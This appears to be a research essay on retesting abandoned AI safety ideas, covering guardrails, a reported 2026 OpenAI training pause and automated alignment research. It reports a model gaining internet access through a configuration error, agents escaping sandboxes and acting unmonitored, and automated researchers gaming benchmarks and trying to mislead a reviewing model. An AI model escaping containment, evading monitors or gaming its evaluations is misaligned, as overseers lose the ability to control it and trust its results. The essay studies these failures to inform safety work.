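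Keeping several theories makes the answers more cautious. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. There is a 95 percent probability that the folder holds temporary files and a 5 percent probability that it holds the only copy of a customer database. A system that kept only the likelier theory would rate the deletion harmless, while a Scientist AI would report a 5 percent chance of serious harm, which is enough reason to stop.

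In June 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gave a formal argument that such a system could be both accurate and safe. The safety part of the argument relies on consequence-invariance, which means roughly that a prediction's effects on the world don't influence how training changes the predictor. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle has the same purpose. Engineers still have to build a system that meets the argument's assumptions.

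LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop the idea, now has the money to try it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it began with 40 million dollars from philanthropists. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments added 300 million Canadian dollars, which will pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Earlier oracle proposals never got far enough for funding to become an obstacle.

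LawZero presents Scientist AI largely as a guardrail, a use the 2025 paper had already suggested. The guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This avoids the economic argument, because companies can keep their agents and add the guardrail. But it gives up the original safety claim of oracle AI, that no powerful system would be acting at all. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of harm, and a company's agents take a million actions a day, it could let through almost 100 harmful actions daily even if every estimate is right. The agents may also learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

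### After the pause of September 2026

One reply to Nardo's question about abandoned ideas predicted that most developers would turn to something like microscope AI once the next training run looked dangerous and they did not know how to control it. Events at OpenAI have partly tested this prediction.

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during training and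 resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI considered the run dangerous enough to stop, which met the first half of the forum prediction's condition. But after 11 days it believed it could control the next one. Outsiders had less reason to be confident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

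OpenAI's response relied on containment and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code. The isolation that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed for oracles is therefore being used again during training, but the isolated systems are still agents.

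OpenAI also kept selling agents. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". Twelve days later it released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use. Exame reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model internal limits who can use it, but the model can still act inside the company, and Anthropic said this would not remove the risk.

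WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants governments to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves too.

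None of these measures replaces an agent with a system that cannot act. The closest to microscope AI is an agreement for Goodfire to analyse OpenAI's models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the purpose is debugging and alignment, so OpenAI will use the analysis to repair its agents. The prediction has not failed, because OpenAI never accepted that it had lost control. But a company that can attribute a dangerous run to a configuration error will usually find it easier to fix the error than to build a different kind of system.

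Shared limits could change the incentives. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later the company's leaders backed industry-wide limits. They cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is the fourth premise of the economic argument.

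But the proposed measure would not favour restricted systems. It is based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. A limit on perplexity would apply to an oracle or a microscope AI as much as to an agent, since all need good predictions. It could even favour agents, because training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining perplexity.

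Developers would have more reason to build restricted systems if a model that cannot act were allowed to exceed the limit with fewer other safeguards. OpenAI's proposal might allow this, since it would let developers go further once they had shown their safeguards were sufficient. But a company can connect an oracle to other software in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to keep checking how the company used the model after approving its design.

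## How much effort a retest deserves

Several of these ideas have an obvious next experiment. Researchers could check whether a language model can use people's mistakes to infer what they wanted, or whether it detects that reading a password makes an agent more powerful. Each experiment might take someone months, and the idea would probably fail again. The experiment could still be worth running, because a small chance of a large benefit can justify a modest amount of work.

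### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains these as two different decisions. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, for example in deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers. They pursue a theory when they work on it, and they often pursue theories that are less believable than their rivals. A new theory starts with less evidence than an established one, and it would never gain more if nobody worked on it.

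Laudan thought it was always rational to pursue the line of research that was solving problems fastest. Under this rule, nobody would return to an abandoned idea, because an idea that nobody works on solves no problems, whether it is hopeless or merely neglected. Fischer also finds that the rule doesn't help much in choosing between new theories, since Laudan does not explain how to measure the rate of progress or how much each problem should count.

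Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat the decision as an investment, weighing the expected gain in knowledge against the resources needed to get it. They take this approach from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce said that a hypothesis researchers can test in two or three days should come before one that needs a month, even if it seems much less likely. For example, if a 2.5-day test has a 2 percent chance of success and a 30-day test has a 10 percent chance, the quick test's chance of success per day is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the slow one, so the quick test should come first.

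How much effort a retest deserves also depends on who is deciding. In *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer define the rationality of pursuing an idea relative to a particular person or group and their goals. A doctoral student who needs publications may be right to avoid a test that will probably fail, even if the field would benefit. An idea can therefore lose all its researchers without any of them making a mistake.

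### Half a researcher-year

Suppose a test of an abandoned idea takes one researcher half a year and has a 5 percent chance of success. If a success is worth V researcher-years, the test pays on average when

0.05 · V > 0.5

V therefore has to be more than 10, which is a low threshold. Arb Research estimated that the mainstream post-training teams have over 500 full-time staff, and a method that saved 500 people one month of work each would be worth about 42 researcher-years.

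The estimate of 5 percent will often come from the idea's supporters, since they know it best. If the real chance is 1 percent, V must be above 50, and saving everyone a month is no longer enough. But people don't always have to agree on the chance. If V is 42, the test is worth running whenever the chance is above 1.2 percent, so a supporter who says 20 percent and a critic who says 2 percent should both want to run it.

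A failed test can be worth something too. If it saves other researchers 0.2 researcher-years, the condition becomes

0.05 · V + 0.95 · 0.2 > 0.5

and V only has to be more than 6.2. If a failure were worth more than about 0.53 researcher-years, the test would pay even if a success were worth nothing. Physicists had something close to this before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, because they agreed that ruling the particle out would also advance the field. An alignment test is rarely so fortunate, since a failure teaches little unless it shows why the idea failed.

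False successes change the answer most. Suppose the test passes every sound idea but also 10 percent of unsound ones. The chance of a real success is still 5 percent, but the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 percent, so about two passes in three are false. If developers trust a false success and deploy a system that does damage equivalent to 100 researcher-years, the condition is

0.05 · V − 0.095 · 100 > 0.5

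and V has to be more than 200.

Developers suffer this loss only if they accept the idea as soon as it passes. They could instead follow a pass with a second half-year test that catches nine in ten of the false successes. They would need this test only 14.5 percent of the time, so it adds 0.07 researcher-years to the expected effort, and the required V falls to about 30. The second test has to be able to catch mistakes the first one misses, because repeating the first would mostly repeat its errors.

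### Designing the test

One claim is that attainable utility preservation failed because nobody could estimate how well an agent could pursue other goals, and that a large language model now can. A good test would keep the agent and tasks the same and change only the source of the estimates. It could compare estimates from a small model, estimates from a large one, and, in an environment simple enough to calculate them, the exact values. If the agent does serious damage even with exact values, a better language model won't fix the method in that environment.

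Changing several things at once makes the result hard to interpret, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on refusals. The impact test should also include an agent that has no penalty but is told to ask before doing anything drastic, since Turner suspected this might work as well.

Researchers should measure usefulness along with safety, because an agent that does nothing would also never steal a password. The zero hacking rate in Heath's reproduction of MONA was hard to interpret for this reason. In this retest, researchers could run each version with several penalty weights and compare versions that complete the same share of tasks. Comparing them this way also avoids rewarding a model for giving larger estimates, which would increase the penalty without making it more accurate.

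Before starting, the researchers should write down which result would count against the idea. They might say that it has failed under these conditions if replacing the small model's estimates with the large model's reduces unnecessary power-seeking by less than half at a 90 percent task completion rate. Otherwise a supporter can respond to any disappointing result by asking for a larger model.

They should then repeat the test with agents and estimators of several sizes. If the penalty misses 20 percent of harmful steps at the smallest size, 10 percent at the next and 5 percent at the largest, the obstacle is shrinking and the idea deserves more work. But if they train the agents against the penalty and the figures become 20, 25 and 35 percent, the agents are learning to evade the penalty faster than the estimates improve. A test at only the smallest size would show 20 percent in both cases.

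### Automated researchers with a score to raise

AI systems may now be able to run such tests cheaply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. (An earlier version on Anthropic's blog had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

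For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, then described a new method in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

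(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

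For all ten behaviours, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations used as an additional check. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

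Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and covered seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods have random scoring errors of typically 2 points, the top scorer will look about 5 points better than it is.

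### What a lower price changes

Running one of these agents costs about 4 dollars an hour in model fees, compared with the 150 dollars an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost 960 dollars, or 6.4 hours of a person's pay, plus computing time. At a 5 percent chance of success, a test at that price is justified if success is worth more than 128 hours of a researcher's time, or about three weeks. At 1 percent, success has to be worth about four months. If automated tests were as informative as careful human ones, judging an idea's chances in advance would matter much less.

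But using fewer resources for a test hardly reduces the harm from trusting a false success. In the earlier example, where such a mistake wasted 100 researcher-years, a test that required no resources would lower the required V only from 200 to 190. Researchers also tend to make more attempts when each test takes less. If each variant of a worthless idea has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 150 independent variants passes is 99.95 percent. A hidden benchmark protects against this, but less so each time researchers use it to choose between methods.

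Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

The agents would probably not revive old ideas by themselves, because they followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Somebody would have to assign them an abandoned idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs without them. But the agents could drop the assigned idea if something else worked better, so a good final score was not necessarily evidence for that idea. In a retest, they would have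 to keep the original mechanism.

### When nobody supplies the score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) had already reported that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents also had a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave two agents, also running on Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with one paper's question going to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

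The agents handled almost all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they abandoned these hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for did not exist. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees.

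This habit would be especially harmful in a retest. If a test passes a sound idea only 30 percent of the time, the required V in the original example rises from 10 to 33. A failure then lowers the chance that the idea works only slightly, from 5 percent to 3.6 percent, even if the test never passes an unsound idea. Yet other researchers may hear only that somebody tried the idea again and it failed.

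Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and the team plans to test newer models. The team found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

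Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes more from the task than the model. Chen and colleagues' agents knew what counted as progress, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would settle the question. So for now, it seems sensible for people to choose the comparisons, the amount of data and the result that would count as failure, and for agents to do the rest.

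### Which failures a test can detect

The easiest failures to test for are those caused by a missing component, because researchers can supply it and see whether the method works. When a method fails because it makes a model less useful, researchers can sometimes detect this by measuring usefulness. But Chen and colleagues checked only three general abilities, so their methods may have damaged others, and no benchmark measures how much lost usefulness a company would accept.

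An experiment can show that an idea fails in principle by producing a counterexample, but only if it tests the right situation. Testing plans one at a time would never show that two plans that are harmless separately can together destroy a company's data. A successful experiment also cannot overturn a theorem, so somebody still has to check which of its premises the new version of the idea drops. For example, no benchmark that scores predictions of behaviour can distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pair from the true one.

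A test may not reveal a failure of relevance, because it measures whether a method achieves its goal, and people have to judge whether that goal matters. Chen and colleagues could study their ten behaviours because benchmarks already existed. More dangerous behaviours might be new, might appear only when an agent works for days, or might be very rare. Even 3,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models often go through.

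*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that automated alignment research could go wrong. The agents might sabotage it. They might find no solution, in which case people would at least know they didn't have one. Or they might produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, so developers wrongly believe a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this third failure could happen even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, because much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check.

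More testing by the same model may not catch such errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. If developers intend to rely on a successful retest, people or an unrelated model should repeat it with new tasks that the original agents didn't help choose.
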